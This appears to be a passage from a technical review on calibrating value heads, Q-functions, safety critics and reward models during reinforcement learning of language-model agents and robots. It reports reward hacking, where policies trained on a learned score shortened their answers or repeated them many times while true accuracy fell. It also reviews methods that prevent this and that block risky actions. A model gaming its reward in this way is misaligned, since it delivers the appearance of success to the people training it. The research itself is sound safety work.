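Raising λ from 0.95 to 0.99 hardly helps, because the look-ahead is still short compared with the answer. *SeeUPO* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, bounds the worst-case error in the advantage by a constant times the largest value error. With a discount factor of 1, the constant is 2 for every λ below 1. This follows from the formula above, because the current error and the weighted average of later errors can each be as large as the largest value error.

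### Collapse on long mathematical answers

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, saw answers become much shorter in this way, and validation accuracy fall, as soon as they began training a 32-billion-parameter model to reason at length about competition problems. They used λ = 0.95 and copied the value head's initial weights from a reward model, both common choices. The reward model had no other role in training. The reward came from a rule-based checker that scored only the final answer, so it did not favor short reasoning.

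The copied value head had the same fault as the one in Huang and colleagues' summariser. It came from a reward model that had learned to score only finished text. Yuan and colleagues found that it gave lower values to less complete text, so it undervalued unfinished answers, most of all at the beginning.

They attribute the shorter answers to a positive bias in the advantages of early tokens. The formula suggests a slightly different explanation, that answers get shorter because stopping prematurely gets a larger bias than continuing. A bias shared by all the possible next tokens would cancel out. In the linear example, a premature stop gets the full +0.50, while a token that continues the answer gets only +0.01 (0.50 from the current error, minus 0.49 from the later ones).

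Their algorithm, Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), makes two changes. The first is value pretraining, in which the researchers freeze the policy, sample answers from it continuously, and train the value head to predict the reward each answer receives. Once the value loss and other measures of fit converge, they save the value head and start every later run from it. Training on complete returns avoids relying on the value head's own predictions, unlike Bellman calibration, which compares each prediction with the next reward plus the next prediction.

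The second change, decoupled estimation, uses λ = 1 for the value head's training target and keeps λ at 0.95 for the policy's advantages. With λ = 0.95 for both, the value head learns mostly from its own later predictions. In the linear example, refitting the value head completely to such a target would replace the error at each token with the error about 20 tokens further on, so clearing the error from a 1,000-token answer would take about 50 refits. With λ = 1, the target is the final reward, which avoids this delay.

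Using an arbitrary value function in the policy gradient can add bias, although Yuan and colleagues argue otherwise to justify using two settings of λ. Their derivation correctly drops the prediction for the current state, but the remaining multi-step returns still contain predictions for later states. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) states that an advantage based on the full return gives an unbiased gradient with any value function, but one that stops after a fixed number of steps is biased unless the value function is exact. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), which introduced the method, likewise says that λ below 1 adds bias only when the value function is inaccurate.

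If the general claim were true, the copied value head could not have biased training towards short answers. Decoupling is still reasonable once pretraining has made the value head fairly accurate.

The main test was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult contest for high-school students.

| Algorithm | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6% |
| PPO with value pretraining | 29.4% |
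| PPO with value pretraining and decoupled estimation (VC-PPO) | 41.9% |
| GRPO | 35.8% |

Value pretraining produced the largest gain, but PPO needed both changes to beat GRPO. It is unclear what the second change contributed, because the run at 29.4 per cent has the same AIME and science test scores as a run with λ = 1 for both the policy and the value head. If these are the same run, the gain from 29.4 to 41.9 comes from less noisy policy updates rather than from correcting the value head faster.

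With a pretrained value head and λ = 1 for its targets, AIME accuracy was 34.3 per cent when the policy's λ was 0.9, 41.3 at 0.95, 41.9 at 0.99 and 29.4 at 1. Setting the policy's λ to 1 removes the bias, but it was not a good substitute for an accurate value head in these runs, probably because it made the advantages noisier. A run with the copied value head and λ = 1 throughout would have tested the cause of the collapse more directly, since according to the formula it would be noisy but have no systematic bias towards stopping.

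Accuracy also varied with the length of value pretraining. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, AIME accuracy was 20.6 per cent with 50 steps of value pretraining, 30.1 with 100 and 25.1 with 150. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the longest pretraining caused overfitting. But the evidence for this is weak, because extending pretraining from 100 to 150 steps did not reduce the share of AIME problems solved at least once in 32 attempts, and scores on science and programming tests hardly changed.

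During pretraining, the value loss fell quickly and then slowly. The researchers think the value head first matched the range of the returns and then learned which tokens made success more likely. These stages correspond roughly to calibration and discrimination. If the first stage ended by step 50, the improvement between 50 and 100 steps came mainly from better discrimination, which a simple correction to the value head's outputs could not have provided.

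### Removing value pretraining from a stronger recipe

VAPO, a later algorithm from ByteDance, which also developed VC-PPO, adds seven changes to PPO. In *VAPO*, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) report a run that keeps every change except value pretraining, a comparison missing from the VC-PPO ablation. The table gives results on AIME 2024.

| Algorithm | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full VAPO | 60% |
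| Without value pretraining | 11% |
| Without decoupled estimation | 33% |
| Without adjusting λ to answer length | 45% |
| Ordinary PPO | 5% |

Removing the value head's pretraining, which lasted only 50 steps, reduced performance the most and led to the same collapse as in ordinary PPO. Each of the four changes not shown in the table accounted for 5 to 14 points.

VAPO sets the policy's λ to 1 − 1/(0.05 × length), which is 0.98 for a 1,000-token answer. The average look-ahead is then 5 per cent of the answer at any length, so the penalty for continuing would stay at about 0.48 for the linear error in the earlier example. This helps explain why adapting λ could not replace value pretraining.

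In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) blame the instability of PPO on the size of the policy updates instead. They reviewed 74 of their own runs on math problems and counted a run as failed if the randomness of the policy's outputs fell or rose sharply. Of the 29 runs with several updates per batch, 23 failed, compared with 8 of the 45 runs with one update per batch. All seven ordinary PPO runs with one update per batch were stable. The runs also differed in starting policy, reward and length limit, so the number of updates may not explain the whole difference.

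Their results do not contradict the explanation based on value errors, because they used λ = 1, and value errors cannot favour stopping at that setting. They also trained the value head alone for the first 30 steps, because the new value head's average prediction started at −5.5, although every return was 0 or 1. The average prediction took about 20 steps to match the average return.

### Why initialisation mattered less in dialogue training

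Zheng and colleagues tried three ways of initializing the value head when they trained a dialogue model with PPO: copying it from the reward model, copying it from the starting policy and adding a random output layer, and pretraining it until its prediction loss was close to zero. The two copying methods led to similar results. Pretraining made the run steadier, and they recommended it as a standard step.

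Answer length is a likely reason for the difference from VC-PPO. At λ = 0.95, each complete refit removes the error from about 20 tokens. A 53-token summary would need about three refits, but a 10,000-token solution would need about 500. On short answers, training can correct the value head before the policy has moved far. Dialogue answers are usually longer than the summaries but much shorter than the reasoning that Yuan and colleagues wanted to preserve.

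The type of reward probably matters too. A learned reward model gives graded scores even to poor answers, so the policy can still learn to improve them. Once the policy has stopped reasoning, a checker gives nearly every answer the same −1, and the policy has little to learn from. Zheng and colleagues also saw answers get longer as the policy learned to exploit their reward model, which would have counteracted a value head that favoured stopping. They used a KL penalty that limited how far the policy could move, whereas Yuan and colleagues set theirs to zero.

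No experiment has varied answer length and reward type separately, so this explanation remains an inference. Zheng and colleagues may also have missed a difference in final quality in their dialogue comparison, because they judged the starting methods mainly by training curves and stopped many of their exploratory runs before the policies reached their best performance.

### Correcting only the level of the predictions

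Value pretraining improves both the scale of the value head's predictions and its ability to tell promising partial answers from poor ones. A simpler experiment in *Darwin Mobile Agent* (Beechey, Yuen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that getting the scale right can be enough to prevent a collapse. The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter agent to carry out eight tasks on cloud-hosted phones. A language-model judge decided whether the agent had succeeded, and returns ranged from 0 to 1.

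In experiments by Beechey and colleagues, the policy collapsed immediately when the value head was randomly initialised. They point out that a random value head can predict returns outside the possible range, which produces wrong advantages. A warm-up phase that trained only the value head, for 30 steps in their main experiment, prevented the collapse. Setting the value head's initial bias to 0.1 with no random variation, so that it predicted 0.1 everywhere, also prevented it. The agent learned faster this way than with a warm-up because policy updates could begin at once. The researchers still recommend a warm-up in case the chosen constant is wrong.

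The algebra shows why a constant works. If the value head predicts c for every state, all surprises before the final token are zero, and the advantage becomes

Âₜ = λᵏ(R − c)

where R is the final reward and k is the number of tokens still to come. With c = 0.1, every token of a successful attempt gets a positive advantage and every token of a failed one gets a negative advantage. The value head gives no credit for good intermediate steps, and early tokens receive a weaker signal, but it does not invent differences between them.

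A constant value head is an acceptable starting point, unlike a constant reward model, because the reward still comes from elsewhere. The phone experiment is therefore unusually relevant to recalibration, because the successful correction added no discrimination. The correction both set the average and removed the random variation, so the experiment does not show which mattered more.

Beechey and colleagues also tested what to do when a technical failure cuts an attempt short. Assuming a future value of zero led to faster learning and more successes than using the value head's prediction. They suggest that a predictable, pessimistic error may be safer than an unreliable estimate. They measured success but not harm, so their result provides little evidence about unsafe exploration, which matters because an agent with a phone can take irreversible actions such as posting on social media.

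Shen, Cheng and colleagues (*S3AC*, 2026) reduced the random variation in a new value head by shrinking its initial weights. They drew the weights with a standard deviation of 1/(H + 1), where H is the number of inputs to the value head. For their 35-billion-parameter model, that was about 0.0005. The average loss over the first 20 pretraining steps was 0.45, compared with 0.72 when the standard deviation was 0.01.

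Shen and colleagues used rewards of 1 and −1 and a loss of half the squared error, so always predicting zero would give a loss of 0.5. With the larger initial weights, the value head at first did worse than that. By the end of pretraining, the losses were 0.21 and 0.24, so most of the difference had disappeared. They did not train policies with each version, so their results don't show how much the initial difference would have harmed policy training.

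### Pretraining on the outputs of several policies

A value head that is calibrated for the starting policy may be badly wrong for later versions of it. Shen and colleagues found that only 5.0 per cent of the starting policy's answers longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 61.8 per cent for a policy trained for 1,600 steps. A value head trained only on the starting policy's answers could correctly learn that very long reasoning usually fails. As the policy improved, that prediction would become too pessimistic and would again penalise long answers.

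To make the value head more accurate at the start of reinforcement learning, researchers pretrained one on answers from policies of different strengths and another on only the starting policy's answers. They then used the same reinforcement learning recipe with both. The value head pretrained on more varied answers predicted returns better early in training, though the other gradually caught up. After 1,600 steps, the policy trained with the first value head averaged 80.78 per cent on seven benchmarks, and the policy trained with the second averaged 79.86 per cent.

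The variety of policies may not explain this difference of less than one point, because the better value head also learned from five times as many answers and almost ten times as many tokens. The researchers also did not systematically test how much results vary between random seeds. In principle, data from stronger policies could make the initial calibration worse, because the starting policy may have almost no chance of correctly finishing a partial answer that a stronger policy could. Developers face a similar mismatch when they pretrain Q-functions, which predict the return from taking a particular action, on data logged by other policies.

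The full S3AC method averaged 80.5 per cent with the 35-billion-parameter model, compared with 76.4 per cent for a modern version of GRPO, but that comparison includes several other changes, such as a method for choosing prompts of suitable difficulty. Each policy update also took 27 to 40 per cent longer with S3AC. For a 1,000-token answer, S3AC's rule sets λ to 0.9993, as shown in the earlier table, so it would be less sensitive than VC-PPO to an error in the initial value head.

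### Value errors combined with a hackable reward

Ordinary PPO collapsed in the VC-PPO and VAPO experiments, but it did not hack the reward. The policy stopped reasoning and gave more wrong answers, which lowered both the measured and the true reward. Yuan and colleagues omitted the KL penalty because they did not expect the policy to hack a rule-based checker. An experiment linking a wrong value head to reward hacking would need to vary the value head while training on a reward that the policy can exploit.

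Zheng and colleagues came close to doing this. Their reward model was hackable, because its scores rose in ordinary PPO runs while people and GPT-4 did not find the answers better. But they varied the value head only in a more stable form of PPO, with a KL penalty and limits on the reward, and they did not report human judgements for each value head. Beechey and colleagues also used an imperfect reward, since their judge agreed with human labels about 90 per cent of the time. They measured success with the same judge, so they could not have detected an agent that had learned to fool it.

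The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Li and colleagues in which a value head became the reward. They trained it for 800 steps of ordinary PPO to predict whether a mathematical answer would be correct, then froze it and used its prediction at the last token as the reward for further training. A policy could exploit this reward by writing shorter answers, because among answers to the same problem with the same outcome, longer ones tended to score lower.

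An early run with the raw score led to clear reward hacking. Answers became 73 per cent shorter within 100 steps. The amount by which the average score exceeded the true accuracy on the training problems grew from 0.19 to 0.70, while accuracy on validation problems fell by 17 points.

The correction used 512 answers from the starting policy, labelled by the checker. Li and colleagues estimated how the score changed with length among correct answers and among incorrect ones, then subtracted the average of the two trends from the score. They chose a threshold so that the share of answers above it matched the share that were correct. The corrected reward was 1 above the threshold and 0 below it, and it agreed with the checker on 93.4 per cent of the labelled answers. The table shows the results of training policies with all or part of this correction.

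| Reward | Change in answer length | AIME 2026 accuracy: best / final |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | −35% | 23.8% / 17.1% |
| Length-corrected score | +34% | 29.2% / 16.2% |
| Length-corrected score, with group averages in place of the value head | +33% | 28.3% / 15.8% |
| Length-corrected score with threshold, average of three runs | Within 13% of the start | 25.7% / 21.2% |
| Exact checker | Roughly unchanged | 25.0% / 21.7% |

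The starting policy scored 21.2 per cent. With the length correction alone, the policy did well for a while, then began repeating its answer, about 68 times per response by step 250. Adding the threshold prevented this because, once an answer passed it, a higher score brought no extra reward. The best scores are noisy because the test has only 30 problems, but the difference in stability is clear. In a separate run, a fixed threshold without the length correction still shortened answers by 20 per cent in 100 steps, so both parts of the correction were useful.

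This is good evidence that correcting a learned reward with a small labelled sample can prevent hacking. It does not show that a value head's errors cause hacking when PPO uses it only to compute advantages. Li and colleagues set λ to 1, so in that role the errors could add noise but could not bias training toward particular answers, and the exploitable bias came from the reward. Replacing the value head's predictions with group averages, as in GRPO, did not prevent the decline, and answers reached the length limit sooner.

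Fu and colleagues, by contrast, saw reward hacking under PPO but not under GRPO. Neither their comparison nor this one isolates the value head. In this one, GRPO's rescaling of the rewards also gave the length correction more influence on the updates.

A more direct test would use one learned reward with a known length bias, keep λ at 0.95, and start from either a copied or a pretrained value head. The formula suggests that the result would depend on the direction of that bias. A value head that undervalues unfinished text would speed up hacking if the reward favoured short answers, but could slow it if the reward favoured long ones. In the second case, correcting the value head before training could make the policy hack the reward sooner.

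## Pretrained value estimates and unsafe exploration in control tasks

Robotics experiments provide some of the clearest evidence that the scale of initial value estimates matters. Keeping pretrained values from falling too low often prevented an early loss of reward, but it did not reliably preserve the pretrained skill once training stopped using the old data. These experiments measured reward rather than accidents. The evidence on accidents comes from work on separate models that predict failure and block risky actions.

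### Overrated actions

A robot or other control agent often learns a Q-function instead of a value head. Q(s, a) predicts the return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy, so the agent can compare actions before trying them. In offline-to-online reinforcement learning, the agent first learns a Q-function and a policy from logged data, then acts and keeps learning from the results.

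Training moves each prediction towards a target that contains another prediction:

target = r + γQ(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state in the log and a′ is the action that the policy would take there. If the log contains no example of a′, the data can't correct a wrong estimate of its value. The policy favours actions with high predicted values, so it tends to pick actions whose values the Q-function overestimates. The target then spreads the error to earlier states.

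This is another case of the winner's curse. Suppose a state offers one familiar action worth 0.5, which the Q-function values correctly, and ten unfamiliar actions worth 0.3 each. If the estimates for the unfamiliar actions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, the highest of them averages about 0.61. The agent will prefer one of the unfamiliar actions in 82 per cent of cases.

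An agent cannot discover from logged data alone that it has overrated an action. The basic link between value errors and unsafe exploration is that once the agent starts acting, it tries the overrated action and learns the true value only after the action has done any damage it causes.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) counters the problem by adding a penalty to the training loss:

α · (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the logged actions)

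Minimising the penalty lowers the predicted values of actions that the policy prefers and raises those of actions in the log. This makes the agent less likely to try unfamiliar actions.

### Values that are too low

*Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) found that this penalty can cause a different failure. In a simulated task of picking up an object, CQL's predictions were far below the true returns when the agent began acting. The agent's performance fell at once and recovered only as the predictions rose to the correct range.

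For example, suppose the pretrained policy's usual action is worth 0.8 but is estimated at 0.1. The agent tries a new action worth only 0.3, and training raises that action's estimate to about 0.3. The new action now has the higher estimate, so the policy moves towards it until training also corrects the estimate for the usual action.

As shown earlier, a constant error in a reward model does not change the optimal policy. A constant error in a Q-function is harmless only while all actions share it, but online training corrects the estimates for some actions before others, which makes the Q-function rank the actions incorrectly.

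Nakamoto and colleagues call a Q-function calibrated if, in every logged state, its average prediction for the policy's actions is at least the true value of some reference policy:

E[Q(s, a)] ≥ V_ref(s), with a drawn from the policy

In practice, the reference policy is the one that produced the logged data. This definition of calibration only requires value estimates to be at least as high as the reference policy's value, so they do not have to match actual outcomes. If the reference policy earns 0.4, an estimate of 0.4 for an action worth 0.8 counts as calibrated, although it is half the true value. The lower bound stops the agent from abandoning that action for one worth 0.3, but not for one worth 0.6.

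Their algorithm, Cal-QL, enforces the bound by changing one line of CQL. In the penalty, it replaces Q(s, a) for the policy's actions with

max(Q(s, a), V_ref(s))

Once a prediction falls below the reference value, V_ref, the maximum no longer depends on the prediction, so the penalty stops pushing it down. The researchers mostly used the returns recorded in the log as V_ref. Like recalibration, Cal-QL therefore uses real outcomes to set the scale, but it does so while the Q-function is still training.

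### What the bound changed

The main tests covered 11 simulated tasks: four in which a four-legged robot crosses a maze, three with a robot arm in a kitchen, three with a robotic hand, and one in which an arm uses camera images to pick up objects. The table shows scores out of 100 before and after online training. The shortfall is the average gap to a perfect score during online training, on a scale from 0 to 1.

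| Task | CQL: score | CQL: shortfall | Cal-QL: score | Cal-QL: shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in the hand | 55 → 13 | 0.86 | 79 → 99 | 0.11 |
| Kitchen, no complete demonstrations | 56 → 50 | 0.55 | 38 → 80 | 0.27 |
| Moving a ball with the hand | 6 → 69 | 0.71 | 3 → 98 | 0.43 |
| Medium maze, varied data | 65 → 98 | 0.06 | 75 → 98 | 0.05 |
| Average of all 11 tasks | 42 → 71 | 0.41 | 44 → 90 | 0.22 |

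Cal-QL and CQL started from about the same average score, so a better starting policy can't explain Cal-QL's advantage. In the kitchen, hand and camera tasks, Cal-QL's early drop in score was also much smaller than CQL's. But the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of initial calibration, because each algorithm kept its own penalty during online training.

Cal-QL's benefit over CQL depended on the logged data. With varied maze data, CQL's predictions were already above the reference value, so Cal-QL's bound rarely applied and the two methods performed alike. Nakamoto and colleagues then built a narrow dataset in which a scripted controller always walked from one fixed start to one fixed goal. On this dataset, CQL's performance dropped when online training began and never recovered, while Cal-QL's did not drop.

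On 15 walking and running datasets, the bound did not help. CQL's average score rose from 66 to 96, with a shortfall of 0.12, while Cal-QL's rose from 60 to 90, with a shortfall of 0.17.

The paper's theoretical analysis splits the shortfall of a policy π from the best policy into two parts:

V* − V_π = (V* − max Q) + (max Q − V_π)

The first part is large when the predictions are too low, and the second is large when they are too high. Max Q cancels when the two parts are added, so lowering every prediction by 0.1 increases the first part and reduces the second by the same amount. Calibration can therefore reduce the total only by changing what the agent does. The resulting guarantee is strongest when the reference policy is nearly optimal, which is consistent with the large gains on narrow logs of skilled behaviour.

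### Losing the pretrained skill for good

Cal-QL kept training on the offline data after the agent began to act. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested fine-tuning without that data. They distinguish unlearning, an early drop in performance from which the agent may recover, from forgetting, a loss so severe that online training can hardly restore the skill.

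On one kitchen task, CQL and implicit Q-learning (IQL), which keeps the policy close to the logged actions, fell to almost zero success when they could no longer use the logged data, and neither recovered. Cal-QL also dropped and then recovered, but it struggled to improve on its pretrained performance. Initial calibration therefore made permanent loss less likely, but the logged data was still needed.

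The researchers varied the share of old data in each training batch from 0 to 25 per cent. With less old data, the Q-values for old situations diverged and the prediction errors for those situations grew. The errors on newly collected data stayed small throughout, so a developer who monitored only the new data could have missed the problem.

The early fall in Q-values has been called a downward spiral. The first online targets depend on predictions for unfamiliar next actions, which the CQL penalty has pushed very low. Training copies those low values to the states the agent is now visiting, and if the penalty is still active, it pushes the predictions even lower. By the time the Q-function recovers, the policy may have lost its skill.

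Their remedy, Warm-Start RL (WSRL), first runs the frozen pretrained policy for 5,000 steps and stores the results. Unlike the value warm-up for language models, this phase only collects data. WSRL then discards the old log and trains both the policy and the Q-function with a standard online algorithm that has no pessimism penalty. Zhou and colleagues say the new data help to "recalibrate" the Q-function, but the method retrains the whole network rather than fitting a correction to its outputs.

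Without the warm-up, results in three environments were worse or much more variable. Using the same number of steps from the old log instead also worked less well, which suggests that the Q-function needed data on the situations the current policy encounters. WSRL's performance still dropped early but recovered quickly.

The researchers also tested WSRL on a real robot arm that had to insert a block with pegs into a frame. The pretrained policy succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. After 11 minutes of warm-up and 7 minutes of training, it succeeded in all 20. An agent that had the same log but no pretraining succeeded in none after 50 minutes. This is a strong result for the whole method, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the warm-up, because the robot test did not include a run without it.

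### Later tests of pretraining and warm-up

Warm-up is not always the best choice. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) compared two groups of methods across 63 combinations of task, dataset and pretraining algorithm, with ten seeds each. One group stayed close to the pretrained policy, using either a warm-up or a pessimism penalty, while the other kept replaying the logged data.

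When the pretrained policy was clearly better than the logged behaviour, the first group won in 24 of 32 cases, and warm-up usually beat the penalty. When the policy was clearly worse, replaying the log won in 19 of 23 cases. In 13 of those 23, resetting the networks to random weights worked better than keeping the pretrained weights, so a badly pretrained agent may have little worth recalibrating.

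The study also suggests that developers shouldn't use pretrained Q-values to choose between these approaches. A rule based on measured returns predicted the better group in 71 per cent of cases, compared with only 51 per cent for a rule based on learned Q-values.

Some performance drops look permanent but reverse slowly. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025), online training with IQL lowered performance in almost all cases, while training with Cal-QL improved it more often. The researchers extended one IQL run, on a simulated hopping robot, to a million steps. Performance fell sharply, recovered, and ended above its starting level, so in a shorter run the drop could have been mistaken for forgetting.

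Other papers treat the early drop in performance as only partly solved. *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (2026) notes that Cal-QL can still lose some of what it learned in pretraining when the agent begins to act, and that WSRL depends on the quality of the original data. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a second value function and trains it on early online samples before fine-tuning begins.

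Pretraining a Q-function may not be worthwhile at all. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (Dong, Polonsky and colleagues, 2026) compared a pretrained Q-function with a randomly initialized one, starting from the same pretrained policy. On six robot manipulation tasks, pretraining the Q-function brought little or no improvement, and in several it slowed learning.

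They argue that the pretrained Q-function learns the wrong target. It estimates returns under the starting policy, while the agent needs to know which actions lead to a better policy. To test this, they trained a starting policy to almost 100 per cent success and trained its Q-function to convergence. Its preferences between actions still differed slightly from those of Q-functions learned through online training.

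Dong and colleagues describe a Q-function whose main problem is that it distinguishes poorly between actions. When the training data come from one policy, they contain little variety in the actions taken in each state, so the Q-function gives all actions nearly the same value. Dong and colleagues collected new data with several policies trained on the same demonstrations, which improved performance by 26 per cent on average over ordinary pretraining. Correcting the scale of the Q-values could not have made the Q-function distinguish between actions it had not learned to tell apart.

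Their pretraining used neither CQL's penalty nor Cal-QL's bound, so the results do not contradict Nakamoto and colleagues. The results do show that comparing Cal-QL only with CQL is incomplete. On narrow logs, Cal-QL may mostly be repairing damage from pessimistic pretraining, and a developer might avoid that damage by keeping the policy and starting with a random Q-function. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, a pretrained Q-function helped most in the mazes, where the log was broad, and gave no extra benefit in some other tasks.

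### Lost reward and real accidents

*GoldenStart* (2026), a paper on another training method, describes Cal-QL as enabling "safer online exploration". But when Nakamoto and colleagues tested Cal-QL, they measured success and reward and did not count collisions, falls or broken objects. An agent with a lower average shortfall spent less time performing badly, but it may not have done less harm.

An agent's reward does not always reflect how safely it behaved. In the peg-insertion test, the agent that never succeeded often stopped moving, which earned no reward but was probably harmless. A robot could also knock over a glass on the way to a successful delivery and still receive full reward.

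If the reward includes a large penalty for accidents, better value estimates could reduce accidents, because the Q-function would also predict the penalties that dangerous actions lead to. This inference is reasonable, but the Cal-QL and WSRL experiments do not test it.

### Models that predict failure

A safety critic is a model that predicts the chance of a failure, such as a fall or a collision, if the agent takes a given action. The agent uses it as a veto, rejecting any action whose predicted risk exceeds a limit. Training resembles that of a Q-function, with failures in place of rewards:

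risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[risk(s′, a′)]

where c is 1 if the agent has failed and 0 otherwise. If γ is below 1, even a perfectly trained critic does not report the true chance of failure. With γ at 0.8, a certain crash ten steps away has a predicted risk of only about 0.11.

Calibration matters more directly here than for a reward model, because the veto compares the prediction with a fixed limit. Suppose the limit is a 5 per cent chance of failure, and the critic predicts 2 per cent for a group of actions that fail 10 per cent of the time. The agent may take any of them. Recalibration would raise the prediction to 10 per cent and block them all, without changing the ranking of actions.

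A developer could get the same result by lowering the limit, much as tuning the KL penalty can replace rescaling the reward. But finding the right limit by trial and error may cause accidents. If a suitable log already exists, recalibration can use the failures it records.

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, trained their critic to overestimate risk by reversing the sign of CQL's penalty, which raises the predicted risk of actions that the policy prefers. The agent samples up to 100 actions until it finds one whose predicted risk is below the limit. If none qualifies, it takes the one with the lowest predicted risk. Recalibration would not affect this fallback choice, which depends only on how the actions rank.

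In simulated navigation, pushing and walking tasks, the method cut the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier methods. Its closest competitor, which estimated uncertainty with an ensemble of critics, also reached a failure rate near zero, but later in training. This suggests that a cautious bias in early risk estimates can prevent accidents. The critic deliberately overstates risk and learns throughout the run, so the experiments do not test calibration before reinforcement learning begins.

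Bharadhwaj and colleagues still saw failures when they set the tolerated failure rate to zero, which they attribute mainly to errors in the critic early in training. Failure rates fell below the chosen tolerance after about 500 episodes. If the rate stayed above a tolerance of 3 per cent for those 500 episodes, there would be at least 15 failures, most of them while the critic was still unreliable.

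### Pretraining a safety critic on recorded failures

Pretraining a critic on failures might prevent some of these accidents. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) pretrained a safety critic on logged examples of constraint violations, such as hitting a wall or toppling a block. When the predicted risk of an action exceeds the limit, a second policy takes over and tries to steer the agent back to safety.

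The experiments compared methods by their ratio of successes to violations, after adding one to each count. The method with a separate recovery policy had a ratio 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method in simulation, and 3 times higher on a surgical robot avoiding obstacles. Most of the competing methods used the same pretrained critic, so the comparison mainly shows the benefit of the recovery policy.

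An ablation on one simulated task bears more directly on the starting estimates. Removing pretraining hurt performance much more than keeping it but not updating the critic and recovery policy online. This is the best evidence here that an agent's initial knowledge of risk affects violations during training. It does not isolate the effect of calibration, because pretraining also taught the critic to distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones and taught the recovery policy how to respond.

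Pretraining also requires examples of failures. The logs for two navigation tasks contained 8,000 steps each, with 455 violations in one and 778 in the other. The researchers produced these violations by steering the simulated agent into obstacles. On a real robot, someone would need to stage such failures under supervision or have records of earlier ones. In the object-extraction task, pretraining on 1,000 steps instead of 20,000 still gave good performance.

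Better predictions would not have prevented every violation. In most tasks, the recovery policy was usually already in control when a violation happened, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy failed to escape it. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the agent could call for human help at that point.

Conformal prediction is a more formal way to set the limit. It uses held-out labelled cases to choose a threshold that misses no more than a chosen share of failures on average, provided that new cases resemble the old ones. Exploration can break that condition by changing which actions the agent takes. Suppose that half of the actions with a predicted risk of 0.02 are slow detours with a true risk of 0.005, and half are shortcuts with a true risk of 0.035. The prediction is correct on average, but if the agent learns to prefer the shortcuts, the failure rate among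 these actions rises towards 0.035.

### How much carries over to language-model agents

Beechey and colleagues trained a phone agent that collapsed or learned depending on its value head's starting predictions, which suggests that the early loss of reward does carry over. The mechanism is not identical, because a Q-function can lead a robot to try an action it has never taken, whereas PPO's value head only evaluates text the policy has already produced.

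PPO also normally trains on fresh outputs, which resembles the setting in which Cal-QL performed poorly without its logged data. But the downward spiral is less likely with PPO, because its value targets do not depend on predictions for actions the policy never took.

*FORCE* (2026) uses Cal-QL to pretrain a vision-language-action model, which controls a robot from images and instructions. This is closer to the language model setting, but the resulting policy still acts in a physical task with a Q-function, so the paper is only indirect evidence about an agent that writes code or sends emails.

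The veto may be the more useful idea for such agents. A developer could train a model to predict whether a command will delete important files or expose private data, recalibrate it on labelled examples, and block commands whose predicted risk exceeds a fixed limit. The same threshold argument would apply, but the labels would be harder to obtain because a leaked password may go unnoticed for weeks, whereas a simulator detects a fallen robot immediately.

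## How calibration changes while the policy is being optimised

A reward model calibrated on the starting policy's outputs may not stay calibrated, because training changes the outputs it scores. The most direct measurement, which used a judge far larger than the policy, found almost no drift in calibration over 100 training steps. In studies with small reward models and heavier optimisation, the reward model's score kept rising after the true reward had started to fall. Labelling new outputs between rounds of training reduces this problem, but none of these studies compares it with recalibrating once at the start.

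### How to measure drift

Researchers measure drift by labelling the policy's outputs at successive training steps and comparing the labels with the reward model's scores. The simplest statistic is the gap between the two, the mean score minus the mean true reward. A steady gap may be harmless, since adding a constant to every score does not change the optimum. A gap that grows during training means that the score is rising faster than the true reward, as it does in reward hacking.

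ECE also reflects errors that cancel out in the average, such as good answers scored too low and bad ones too high. It is never smaller than the size of the gap. Neither statistic measures discrimination, so researchers also need AUROC or, better, the share of cases in which a correct answer scores higher than a wrong answer to the same prompt.

A fixed benchmark cannot show drift in a frozen reward model, because neither the benchmark's answers nor their scores change during training. It can also hide a difference in calibration that exists from the start. Agnihotri and Kapoor calibrated two judges on the same answers from four other models. The judges had similar ECEs on those answers, 0.048 and 0.062, but 0.074 and 0.141 on answers from the policy that Agnihotri and Kapoor went on to train.

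They could label all 25,600 outputs of each run because a program can check a mathematical answer against a key. Developers who need a learned reward usually have no such key, so they have to collect a label for every output they check. At the better judge's error level, 200 labelled outputs would be enough to estimate the gap to within about 0.04 either way, and 1,000 to within 0.02. Estimating ECE takes more labels, because with 200 outputs spread over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated score would show an ECE of a few hundredths by chance.

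### A judge that stayed calibrated for 100 steps

The better judge is a 27-billion-parameter language model with an added output layer that assigns a probability to each option for a question such as "Is the final answer correct?" Agnihotri and Kapoor asked the question with the options in both orders, averaged the results, and fitted the two Platt parameters on 1,024 labelled answers. They then froze the judge and used its probability as the reward for 100 steps of GRPO. At each step, the policy, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote eight answers to each of 32 math problems.

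The second judge had the same underlying model, prompt and calibration procedure as the first, but took its probability from the softmax, the model's ordinary next-token output. Other runs used the answer key or a coin flip as the reward. The table shows each judge's calibration on the policy's outputs and the policy's final accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 held-out problems.

| Reward | ECE | Mean score minus accuracy | AUROC | MATH500 accuracy |
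|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with added output layer | 0.074 | −0.04 to −0.06 | 0.956 | 76.8% |
| Softmax judge | 0.141 | −0.09 to −0.13 | 0.943 | 75.5% |
| Answer key | – | – | – | 76.9% |
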